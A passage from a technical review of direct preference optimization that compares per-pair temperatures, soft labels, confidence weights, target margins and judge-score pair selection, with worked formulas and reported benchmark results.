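The loss confirms this when labels are mixed. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the labels on a certain kind of pair favor one response and the rest favor the other. The average loss is

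$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$, or

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If nine in ten labels agree, the best margin is about 7.3 with $\beta = 0.3$ and about 73 with $\beta = 0.03$, so the higher temperature leads to a tenth of the change. If every label agrees, there is no best margin, but a pair with a higher temperature still reaches any given loss with a smaller change in the model.

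He and colleagues use both readings. In the main text, they say that small values of $\beta$ give softer updates and a tighter anchor to the reference. In the appendix, they explain that they kept the minimum temperature above zero because the reference stops constraining the model as $\beta$ approaches zero. These claims are incompatible as general statements, but they describe different stages of training.

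A simplified calculation shows how long the first stage lasts. Suppose that each pair trains alone by plain gradient descent and that the size of $\nabla\Delta$ stays constant. The margin then grows in proportion to the push, and integrating gives

$$\Delta + \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}-1}{\beta} = \beta t$$

where $t$ is training time in arbitrary units. The pair with $\beta = 0.3$ reaches a margin of 10.4 at $t \approx 275$, when the pair with $\beta = 0.03$ has reached only 4.0. The second pair doesn't catch up until $t \approx 1{,}170$, when both margins are about 15.4. The higher temperature therefore produces the larger change in a short run and the smaller one in a long run. Real pairs share the same parameters and affect one another, so the exact times mean little, but the order of events should be similar.

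The effect of $\beta$ also depends on whether it differs between pairs. In ordinary DPO, raising $\beta$ multiplies the initial push of every pair by the same number. Adam, the most common type of optimizer for language models, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so this shared factor largely cancels. The pushes still fade faster, which is why developers who choose one $\beta$ for a whole run tend to think of it as controlling how close the model stays to the reference. With per-pair temperatures, the differences between pushes don't cancel, and early in training they determine which pairs have the most influence.

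A developer can also separate the two effects by combining a temperature with a weight of $\beta/\beta_i$:

$$L_i = -\frac{\beta}{\beta_i}\log\sigma(\beta_i\Delta_i)$$

Every pair then starts with the same push, $\beta/2$, and $\beta_i$ controls only how soon the push fades. Comparing this loss with SP²DPO's and with plain weights would show which of the two effects helps.

### Temperatures that change during training

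In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) start from the second reading of $\beta$. They also raise $\beta$ as the gap grows, but for the opposite reason. They see a high $\beta$ as a way to update cautiously on pairs that are easy to tell apart, and a low $\beta$ as a way to update boldly on close pairs, which they consider more informative.

Their evidence comes from Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 human-labelled dialogues. They treated the original pairs as having a small gap. To create a large-gap version, they kept the preferred responses and replaced the rejected ones with the output of a small fine-tuned model. On the small-gap data, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of Pythia-1.4B, another small model, from 42% to 33%. On the large-gap data, raising $\beta$ tended to help. Each run used one $\beta$ for all its pairs, so the experiment shows how far a model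 should move on each kind of data, not which pairs should have more influence within a run.

The method measures the gap by the model's own margin instead of a judge's score. The formula for a single pair is

$$\beta_i = \big[1 + \alpha\,(M_i - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0, \qquad M_i = \beta_0\Delta_i$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the usual temperature, typically 0.1, $M_0$ is a running average of $M_i$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the temperature varies. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $M_0 = 1$, a pair with a margin of 10 has a temperature of 0.10, and one with a margin of 20 has 0.15. At a margin of −20, the temperature would be −0.05, which would reverse the direction of training, so an implementation needs a minimum temperature.

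All margins are zero on the first step, so β-DPO begins as ordinary DPO, and its temperatures differ only once the margins do. SP²DPO's temperature differences have their largest effect on that first step. The two methods can therefore both assign high temperatures to large gaps and still have different effects. If SP²DPO helps, part of the reason may be the one Wu and colleagues give, that it keeps the model from moving too far on easy pairs.

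Wu and colleagues found that using a separate temperature for each pair worked badly. They mixed small-gap and large-gap pairs and compared the per-pair formula with a version that uses the average $M_i$ of each training batch. With 10% large-gap pairs, the win rate was 50.2% for ordinary DPO, 49.2% with per-pair temperatures and 57.7% with batch temperatures. With 40% large-gap pairs, the win rates were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%. They attribute the poor per-pair results to outliers, which receive extreme temperatures and then become more extreme.

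This is only a limited warning for SP²DPO, because it fixes its temperatures before training and keeps them between 0.03 and 0.3, so a growing margin can't feed back into the temperature. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, also got good results with temperatures that vary by pair. At each step, they estimate how well the model would separate the two responses if $\beta$ were slightly lower or higher, by exaggerating or shrinking the difference between the outputs of the model and the reference. This requires no extra passes through either. They lower or raise $\beta$ for that step if doing so would separate the pair better, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

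Lee and colleagues report that this method beat β-DPO and most other variants of DPO on chatbot benchmarks. Each adjustment is small, and after every step the shared $\beta$ becomes the average of the values just used. The instability Wu and colleagues saw therefore seems to come from large, self-reinforcing changes rather than from per-pair temperatures themselves. Neither method uses a judge's estimate of the gap, so these results don't show whether such estimates are useful for setting temperatures.

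### Geometric averaging

A panel's estimate can also be a probability $p$ that the preferred response is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) puts this probability into DPO by replacing each response's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both:

$$\pi(y_w) \to \pi(y_w)^{p}\,\pi(y_l)^{1-p}, \qquad \pi(y_l) \to \pi(y_w)^{1-p}\,\pi(y_l)^{p}$$

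The same replacement applies to the reference model. Taking logarithms and subtracting, the coefficient on $\log\pi(y_w)$ is $p - (1-p)$, or $2p-1$, and the coefficient on $\log\pi(y_l)$ is the negative of that. The margin therefore shrinks by a factor of $2p-1$, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(2p-1)\Delta\big)$$

This is DPO with a per-pair temperature of $\beta(2p-1)$. The temperature is $\beta$ when $p = 1$, $0.5\beta$ when $p = 0.75$, and $0.1\beta$ when $p = 0.55$. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, so the pair has no effect on training, whereas an ordinary soft label of 0.5 pulls the margin back to zero if the model has come to favor either response.

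SP²DPO's formula is a special case, because its temperature of $0.03 + 0.27g$, where $g$ is the combined gap, equals $0.3(2p-1)$ with $p = 0.55 + 0.45g$. In effect, He and colleagues train as though the preferred response had at least a 55% chance of being better, even when the judges see no gap. A pair with $p$ just above one half also has the weakness of any low-temperature pair, which is that its push starts small but fades slowly as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.3$, a pair with $p = 0.55$ pushes harder than one with $p = 0.95$ once both margins pass about 11. The push is zero at every margin only when $p$ is exactly one half.

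The experiments used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to estimate $p$ from its token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the responses. A smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, was then trained on the pairs and compared with PaLM 2-L and GPT-4. The table shows how often its answers won.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
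| Everyday planning, against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday planning, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |

Geometric averaging performed best throughout, but PaLM 2-L also judged the results, so part of the gain may come from fitting that judge's preferences more closely. The datasets were built to contain many uncertain pairs. In the original versions of the popular datasets, PaLM 2-L mostly gave probabilities between 0.95 and 1, which produce a factor between 0.9 and 1 and so change little.

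### Weighting by confidence

The same factor can go outside the logarithm as a loss weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, did this with labels from very small models. They trained a scoring model of 125 million or 500 million parameters on the human-labelled part of a dataset, usually 30%. This model then scored both responses in each remaining pair, chose the one with the higher score $s^+$ over the one with the lower score $s^-$, and set the weight:

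$$w = 2\big(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ is the probability $p$ that the chosen response is better, so the weight is $2p-1$. With the same $p$ and $\beta$, confidence weighting and geometric averaging give identical pushes on the first step. Later, confidence weighting keeps the ratio of pushes between pairs constant, while geometric averaging lets the pushes on uncertain pairs catch up with those on confident pairs.

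Afzali and colleagues then trained larger models on the weighted pairs. They measured the share of prompts on which an independent reward model preferred the model's answer after preference training to its answer before. Over three datasets, two model families and three training losses, the average was 69.1% with confidence weights, 65.7% with an earlier method that uses a small model's labels without weights, and 65.8% with human labels on the same pairs. In another test, confidence weights with 30% of the human labels beat ordinary DPO with all of them, by 68.8% to 66.4% for OPT-1.3B and by 70.6% to 65.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

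These comparisons overstate what the weights contribute. The earlier method trains its small model differently, and its labels matched human labels only 54.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for the new scoring model. Better labels could explain much of the difference. In the comparison with human labels, each model was first trained to imitate the responses its own labels favored, so the models had different starting points and were measured against different baselines. All results come from single runs.

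A test of four weight formulas gives cleaner evidence because the labels stay the same. The formula above averaged 72.7% on the Qwen models. Using $p$ itself as the weight, which gives even a coin-flip label a weight of 0.5, averaged 69.4%. Using the raw score difference, capped at 1, averaged 68.4%, and a scaled-down version averaged 70.1%. When about a third of the labels are wrong, it seems to matter that weights can fall close to zero. SP²DPO never sets the temperature below a tenth of its maximum, and these results suggest testing a lower minimum.

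Weighting by the size of the gap has an older precedent in Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They had three to five people compare each pair and say whether one response was slightly better, better or much better. After averaging, each pair had a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3, which they used as a weight when training a reward model:

$$L = -m\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. A pair with $m = 3$ counts as if it appeared three times in the data. On RewardBench, the reward model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7%, compared with 91.5% both for the ordinary loss and for one that uses $m$ as a target margin. When training started from a reward model already trained on separate ratings, the weighted loss scored 93.7%, the ordinary loss 92.7% and the margin loss 93.0%.

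The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same weights in DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.0% with weights, 40.4% without them and 41.1% with target margins, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. They conclude that weighting worked best of the three, but the data are consistent with no difference. The training set had only 6,766 pairs, and they had already removed pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference, so the weights had little noise left to suppress.

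*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) recommends the opposite weighting. It uses a reward model to measure the gap, then gives more weight to pairs with small gaps and less to pairs with large ones. The reasoning is that a model learns easy pairs quickly and can become overconfident on them, while it can still learn from close pairs. If the reward model strongly prefers the rejected response, the label may be wrong, so the method uses the ordinary DPO loss.

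Whether close pairs should get more or less weight depends on why their gaps are small. If their labels are mostly noise, as with Afzali and colleagues' small scoring models, they deserve less. If the labels are reliable and the differences subtle, they may deserve more. Wu and colleagues found signs of both. They describe close pairs as the most informative, but their models improved when they dropped the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients. They say these pairs have the smallest margins and are especially prone to flipped labels. SP²DPO's effective gap doesn't separate these cases, but a developer could base the weight on confidence alone, so that pairs with small but certain gaps keep their full weight.

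### Keeping the comparison fair

Changing weights or temperatures can also change the overall speed of training. With plain gradient descent, doubling every weight is the same as doubling the learning rate. A weighted method may therefore beat an unweighted one because of the change in speed, not because of which pairs received more weight.

For weights, the remedy is to divide each one by the average:

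$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The average weight is then 1, as in ordinary DPO. Adam already cancels most of a constant factor, but the division is still worthwhile because some settings, such as a limit on the size of each update, depend on the scale of the loss. It also makes weights from different formulas comparable.

Temperatures are harder to match, because giving two methods the same average $\beta$ equalizes the average push at the start, but the pushes then fade at different rates. The average mattered in the geometric-averaging experiments, where ordinary DPO did best on the planning data with $\beta = 0.1$ and geometric averaging did best with 0.3. The factor $2p-1$ lowers every temperature, and the higher $\beta$ partly restores the average. If both methods had used 0.1, geometric averaging would have trained with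 a much lower temperature than DPO, and the comparison would have mixed the effects of the average and of the differences between pairs.

He and colleagues trained all their methods with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and amount of data. They compared SP²DPO with ordinary DPO and with a control that draws each pair's temperature at random between 0.03 and 0.3, for an average of 0.165. SP²DPO has the same average temperature only if the average combined gap is 0.5. If the average gap were 0.7, its average temperature would be 0.219.

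A better control would shuffle SP²DPO's own temperatures among the pairs. This keeps their average and spread the same and removes only the connection between a pair's temperature and its gap. A second baseline is ordinary DPO with $\beta$ set to the average of the SP²DPO temperatures. Each method should also have its own tuned learning rate, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of three losses, because a rate that suits one distribution of pushes may be too high or too low for another.

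## Using the gap to set targets or to select pairs

Weights and temperatures control how strongly each pair affects training, but they don't specify how far apart the two responses should end up. A developer can also use the gap to set a target for each pair's implicit margin. A cruder and more common use is to train only on pairs with large gaps.

### Target margins

The smallest change to the DPO loss subtracts an amount $m_i$ that grows with the gap:

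$$L_i = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i - m_i)$$

Meta trained the reward model for Llama 2 with a loss of this form in 2023, using larger margins for pairs that human raters had placed further apart. Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the idea to DPO. They set

$$m_i = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

where $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. A developer who already has a combined gap $g_i$ could simply use $m_i = \alpha g_i$.

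The reasoning starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a preference as a comparison of two rewards with random noise added. In DPO, $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the probability that the preferred response has the higher noisy reward. Subtracting $m$ from $\beta\Delta$ gives the probability that its noisy reward is higher by at least $m$, and training maximises that probability instead.

Despite its name, a target margin sets no stopping point. The push is $\beta\,\sigma(m_i - \beta\Delta_i)$, which is the ordinary DPO curve moved to the right by $m_i/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $m = 2$, the push falls to half its maximum at a margin of 20 instead of 0, and it never reaches zero. Relative to ordinary DPO, the push is larger by a factor of

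$$\frac{\sigma(m-\beta\Delta)}{\sigma(-\beta\Delta)} = \frac{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{\beta\Delta - m}}$$

For $m = 2$, this factor is 1.8 at the start of training and approaches 7.4 as the margin grows. A target margin therefore acts like a weight that increases during training, whereas a high temperature pushes hard early and fades sooner. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, Erin's pair pushes about 1.6 times as hard as the dog pair at first and 4.5 times as hard once both margins reach 30.

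The right size for $m$ depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets a single margin from a percentile of the model's own gaps. On a dataset with small gaps, the 99.9th percentile sharply lowered performance and led to repetitive text, while on a dataset with large gaps, the 95th percentile was too low. There is little evidence that margins should differ between pairs. In DPO runs by Wang and colleagues, margins based on human ratings gave no clear gain.

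### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "the preferred response is better" with a probability $p_i$ that it is better:

$$L_i = -p_i\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i) - (1-p_i)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)$$

The push is now $\beta\,\big(p_i - \sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\big)$. It is zero when the margin $\Delta_i$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, the same margin as for conflicting labels, because a soft label of 0.9 has the same average loss as ten copies of a pair with one label reversed. With $\beta = 0.1$, this margin is about 6.2 for $p_i = 0.65$ and 29.4 for $p_i = 0.95$. Above this margin, the push changes sign and reduces $\Delta_i$.

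Ordinary soft labels did worse than DPO in the geometric-averaging experiments. A likely reason is that matching a probability is a different goal from writing better answers. If a judge gives $p = 0.65$ to a response that is better, the loss keeps the model from strongly favoring it.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, studied Direct Nash Optimization, which starts from soft labels but selects pairs in practice. A response's reward is its expected win rate against the current model's own answers, and the soft label is $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $p$ can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, even if one response always wins and the other always loses. The practical version rescales the rewards, keeps only pairs with a large score difference, and treats their labels as certain, so the loss becomes that of ordinary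 DPO. The weakness, as Tsai and colleagues point out, is that a large difference on a 0-to-6 rating scale is not a calibrated difference in reward.

### Regression on a reward difference

If a developer has an estimate $d_i$ of the reward difference itself, the loss can ask the model to reproduce it:

$$L_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta\Delta_i - d_i)^2$$

The best margin is $d_i/\beta$. Fisch and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2024 as reward distillation, with $d_i$ taken from a separately trained reward model. They also trained against a family of reward models to make the result less dependent on the errors of any one model. A panel of judges could be used similarly, although a bias shared by all the judges would still affect the target.

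Soft labels can aim for the same margin if $p_i = \sigma(d_i)$. NVIDIA's reward-aware objective for Nemotron-4, also from 2024, works this way up to a scale factor. The two losses have the same optimum but approach it differently, as the pushes for $\beta = 0.1$ show:

| Margin Δ | Ordinary DPO | Target margin, m = 2 | Soft label, p = 0.95 | Soft label, p = 0.65 | Regression, d = 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
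| 0 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 0.194 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.007 | −0.023 | 0.094 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.027 | −0.0003 | −0.030 | −0.006 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 0.012 | −0.003 | −0.033 | −0.106 |

The important difference between the columns is how the push depends on $d$, since a developer can adjust the overall size of the regression column by changing the learning rate. Regression gives a pair with $d = 10$ nearly 17 times the initial push of a pair with $d = 0.6$, while soft labels give it only 3.4 times as much. A single absurdly high score can therefore do much more damage under regression.

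### What each use needs from the score

| Use | What the score must supply |
|---|---|
| Keeping a fixed share of the pairs | The order of the pairs |
| Target margin | The relative sizes of the gaps, with α tuned by experiment |
| Soft label | A calibrated probability that the preferred response is better |
| Regression | A difference in reward, measured in log-odds |

A gap score from 0 to 1 meets only the first requirement without further work. Even a fixed threshold needs more than a ranking of the pairs, because a strict judge and a generous one would keep different pairs at the same cutoff.

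The effective gap is not a probability. If two responses differ by one spelling mistake, their effective gap might be 0.05, while 99% of people would choose the clean version. Using 0.05 as $p$ would train the model as if the label were almost certainly wrong. Rescaling with $p = 0.5 + g/2$ gives 0.525, which is close to a coin flip and still far too low.

A small set of human judgments can supply the missing units. The developer shows people a few hundred pairs in random order, without the labels, and asks which response is better. A logistic regression then relates their answers to the gap:

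$$P(\text{person agrees with the label}) = \sigma(a + b\,g_i)$$

Suppose that people agree with 60% of labels at a gap of 0.1 and 90% at a gap of 0.8. The log-odds are 0.41 and 2.20, so $b \approx 2.56$ and $a \approx 0.15$. A pair with a gap of 0.5 then has log-odds of 1.43, which is the regression target $d_i$, and a soft label of 0.81. With $\beta = 0.1$, both losses are lowest at a margin of about 14.3. With 300 pairs spread evenly over the scale, the standard error of $b$ is roughly 0.5, so the targets would be approximate but usable.

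Calibration can also restore some of what SP²DPO loses by telling judges which response won. If people mostly reject the labels on pairs with very low gaps, $a$ is negative, $p_i$ falls below one half for those pairs, and training reverses their labels. The fit would be better with magnitude and confidence as separate terms, since the spelling pair has a tiny magnitude but a high confidence. The result would still measure how many people agree, so a near-unanimous preference for correct spelling would get a distant target. To measure the size of the quality difference, a developer has to ask people about it directly.

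### Selecting pairs by score difference

Developers of recent open models mostly use judge scores for the least demanding purpose, which is selecting pairs. For *LLM-jp-4*, a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sampled four responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train. One judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and kept the pair if the top score was above 6 and the difference was at least 2 points. For safety prompts, where responses were scored from 1 to 5, they required a top score above 3 and a difference of at least 1.

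They also dropped pairs in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other, to limit length bias. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model. They did not use the scores after selection, and they trained on every pair with the same $\beta$ of 0.5.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, also compared the best and worst of four responses, but required a difference of 1.0 on a composite score. Their judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated each response on several qualities from 1 to 5. In the composite, overall quality and answer completeness had weights of 3 each, the reasoning's completeness and use of Cantonese 2 each, response length 1.5 and reasoning length 0.8.

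The thresholds of 2 points and 1 point can't be compared, and a threshold on the composite score can easily select for length instead of quality. Cheng and colleagues rescaled the judge's ratings to between 0 and 1 but entered length as the logarithm of the number of characters. If these are natural logarithms with no further scaling, doubling a response's length adds $1.5 \times \log 2$, or about 1.04, which is enough to pass the 1-point threshold with no difference in quality. Raising the overall rating by a full point adds only 0.75. The preferred response also had to contain a longer final answer than the rejected one.

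After the training, the smaller model resumed writing out its reasoning, which was Cheng and colleagues' main goal, and its benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2. But the benchmark's instructions required a single-letter answer, and the share of answers containing only the letter fell from 70% to 10%. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because 29 of its 84 answers didn't begin with an option letter. Cheng and colleagues blame their selection rule, which rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions.

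Whole-number scores also leave many ties at the top and bottom, which Liu and colleagues broke at random. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another family of open models, avoids most ties by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Its judge rated four aspects of each response in separate calls, but the ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so their average reflects little more than one general impression.

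### Why extremes overstate the gap

Picking the highest and lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the true difference, because error probably raised the highest score and lowered the lowest.

Suppose four responses are equally good and the judge's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest and lowest scores will differ by 2.06 points on average. They will differ by at least 2 points about 49% of the time, so a 2-point threshold would keep nearly half of these pairs even though there is nothing to learn from them.

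If the responses do differ, the gap is real but too large. Let true quality vary between responses with variance $G$ and let the errors have variance $V$. On average, the real share of the measured gap is

$$\frac{G}{G+V}$$

With $G$ and $V$ both equal to 1, the measured gap between the highest- and lowest-scored of four responses averages 2.91 points, while the true gap between those two responses averages 1.46. Raising the threshold removes many of the empty pairs but doesn't correct the remaining gaps, so a measured gap of 4 still corresponds to a true gap of about 2.

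For selection alone this does limited harm, because the pairs stay in roughly the right order. It matters more if the developer uses the same scores as regression targets, since the model would be trained toward margins twice as wide as they should be. A panel helps by reducing $V$. If three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging their scores raises the real share from 50% to about 63%. With a panel, the developer can also easily reduce the exaggeration by choosing the two responses with one judge's scores and measuring the gap with the others'. If the judges' errors were independent, the second measurement would average 1.46, as it should, but shared errors would leave part of the exaggeration in place.

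Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that some exaggeration is useful because label noise leads models to underestimate reward differences. Suppose the true reward difference is 2 and noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The chance that the label favors the better response is then 98% in one case and 50% in the other, or 74% on average. A model fitted to those labels would infer a reward difference of only 1.05. Selecting pairs with large measured gaps mostly keeps the cases where the noise was positive, which raises the estimate. In this example it would rise to 4, so the two errors don't cancel exactly. Deng and colleagues consider early stopping or some other restraint on training essential.

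### The dispute over large gaps

Deng and colleagues report some of the best results for selecting large gaps. Training on 10% of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by 3 to 8 points over training on all of it, across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They did not rely on one score. They found that pairs with the largest gaps under one strong reward model could look ambiguous to another, so they converted each source's gap into a probability $p_k$ and combined the sources:

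$$P = \frac{\prod_k p_k}{\prod_k p_k + \prod_k (1-p_k)}$$

Three sources at 0.9 give $P = 0.999$, while two at 0.9 and one at 0.05 give 0.81. A source at 0 makes $P$ 0, unless another source is at 1. The formula adds the sources' log-odds as though each were independent evidence, so a panel with shared errors would produce probabilities that are far too high. That makes $P$ a poor soft label, but it can still be used to rank pairs for selection.

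Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar result on reasoning tasks. A judge rated the reasoning in both responses on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the last. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat training on all 16,500. They also widened the gap by having stronger models write the preferred responses, while the same small model wrote the rejected ones. The average gap in step-by-step coherence rose from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Performance improved steadily on science and programming but barely changed on mathematics, the subject of the training data.

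A small subset can match the full dataset because its pairs are better or because the full dataset is repetitive. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap on their 0-to-6 scale, in runs that date from 2024, and measured the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Mean rating of rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
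| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The model started at 31.7%, so every threshold helped, but none was clearly better than the others. Training on 1,815 pairs worked as well as training on 148,764, which might favor selecting large gaps, but 1,815 random pairs might have done as well too. Each result also comes from one run, and the number of training steps changed along with the threshold.

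*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared selected pairs with random ones. Its method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implicit reward. This gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was stability on a harmlessness task, where random selection lowered the small model Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with huge variation between runs, while the selected pairs left it unchanged. This is evidence against selecting pairs by the model's own gaps, but judges' scores contain information that the model lacks, so selecting by them could still work better.

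A wide gap between the models that wrote the responses doesn't guarantee useful pairs either. In one case from *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the preferred responses came from a 7-billion-parameter search model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter version of the same model. Training the stronger Qwen3-8B on these pairs lowered its F1 score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

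The most informative experiments hold the preferred responses fixed and change only the rejected ones. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code. The preferred responses were correct solutions from GPT-4o, and the rejected ones were solutions that failed at least one test. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems after training with failed solutions from its own original version. With failed solutions from a 1-billion-parameter model, it solved 63.3%, and mixtures of the two gave results in between. This supports wider gaps, since the larger model's failures are more often near misses. But when gibberish replaced the failed solutions, which presumably makes the gap as wide as possible, the three largest of the four models did little better than with further training on the correct solutions alone.

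Cai and colleagues then chose between failed solutions that passed the same share of tests and had nearly the same length. The model in training learned more from solutions to which it assigned a low probability than from those to which it assigned a high one, scoring 63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case. A judge that scored only correctness would have given both groups the same gap.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the judged gap with the state of the model. They observe that selecting by an external score and selecting by the model's implicit margin often give contradictory results on the same data. Their measure is the distance from the current implicit margin to the target, roughly $d_i - \beta\Delta_i$ in the regression notation. Pairs rank highest when the external gap is large and the model has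 not yet learned it. Models trained on pairs chosen this way did better than models trained on pairs chosen by either margin alone.

In DPO, every implicit margin is zero before training, so this measure would at first repeat the external gap. Deng and colleagues use a shortcut that could avoid this problem. They train a small model on a random part of the data and compute its implicit margins for the remaining pairs. The margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly, so a small model may be enough to predict, with fairly little compute, which large gaps a bigger model would learn anyway.

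## What training on combined scores has achieved

Combining judges' scores is worthwhile only if it produces better models than a developer could train without the scores. He and colleagues tested this on four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They trained each model for one pass through the 59,960 pairs and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

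| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 38.96 | 30.65 | 13.68 |
| Random temperatures | 6.02 | 39.35 | 32.02 | not run |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.1 | 7.45 | 40.59 | 34.80 | 31.26 |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.3 | 5.14 | 41.08 | 34.46 | 32.57 |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.5 | 5.43 | 40.58 | 33.55 | 31.11 |
| One judge, one template (mean of nine runs) | 6.52 | 41.02 | 32.60 | 28.64 |
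| Full ensemble | 6.82 | 41.02 | 34.19 | not run |
| Best SP²DPO run | 7.55 | 42.15 | 34.19 | 31.23 |

The full ensemble, with three judges and three templates, beat random temperatures by 0.80, 1.67 and 2.17 points on the three models where both were run. It came within 0.63 points of the best ordinary DPO run on each of these models but did not beat it on any.

He and colleagues present this as a success because their method matches tuned DPO without trying several values of β for each model. But always using DPO with β = 0.1 also avoids those trials. That setting beat the ensemble on Qwen3 and Llama and trailed it by 0.43 points on Gemma. On Mistral, it narrowly beat all nine SP²DPO runs. Even with the worst β tried, DPO beat 14 of the 16 SP²DPO runs on Llama and eight of the nine on Mistral, the two larger models.

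Varying the temperature from pair to pair may itself harm training. Random temperatures averaging 0.165 did worse than ordinary DPO with β fixed at 0.1 or 0.3, by 1.2 to 1.7 points on Gemma and 2.4 to 2.8 points on Llama. On Qwen3, one of the two fixed settings did better than random temperatures and the other did worse. A possible explanation is that random variation harms training and the judges' scores undo most of the damage by giving high temperatures to suitable pairs. If so, the scores contain useful information, but using them to set temperatures is no better than keeping β fixed. Wu and colleagues also got poor results from per-pair temperatures in their work on β-DPO.

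### How much of this is noise

If each AlpacaEval verdict were simply a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on 805 prompts would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

This is about 1.7 points for win rates of 34% or 41%. The estimate is rough because the judge gives probabilities and the length correction changes the calculation. It also understates the precision of differences between two models, since both answer the same prompts.

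The nine runs with one judge and one template give a more direct estimate of the noise between runs. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on Qwen3 and Gemma and 0.5 on Llama. Part of this spread may reflect real differences between the judges' scores, but if all of it is noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.1 points. The ensemble's deficits against tuned DPO are therefore too small to distinguish from noise. Its three leads over random temperatures add up to about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But each model has only one run with random temperatures, so a single unlucky run could account for much of the combined lead.

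Some runs also fell much further from the average than these standard deviations suggest. One Mistral run, which used Gemini-2.0-Flash's scores under the auditor template, reached only 20.98%, while the other eight Mistral runs ranged from 28.47% to 31.23%. The same temperatures gave ordinary results on Gemma and Llama, so something else probably went wrong in that training run. Excluding it raises the Mistral average from 28.64% to 29.60%, which is still below every DPO run.

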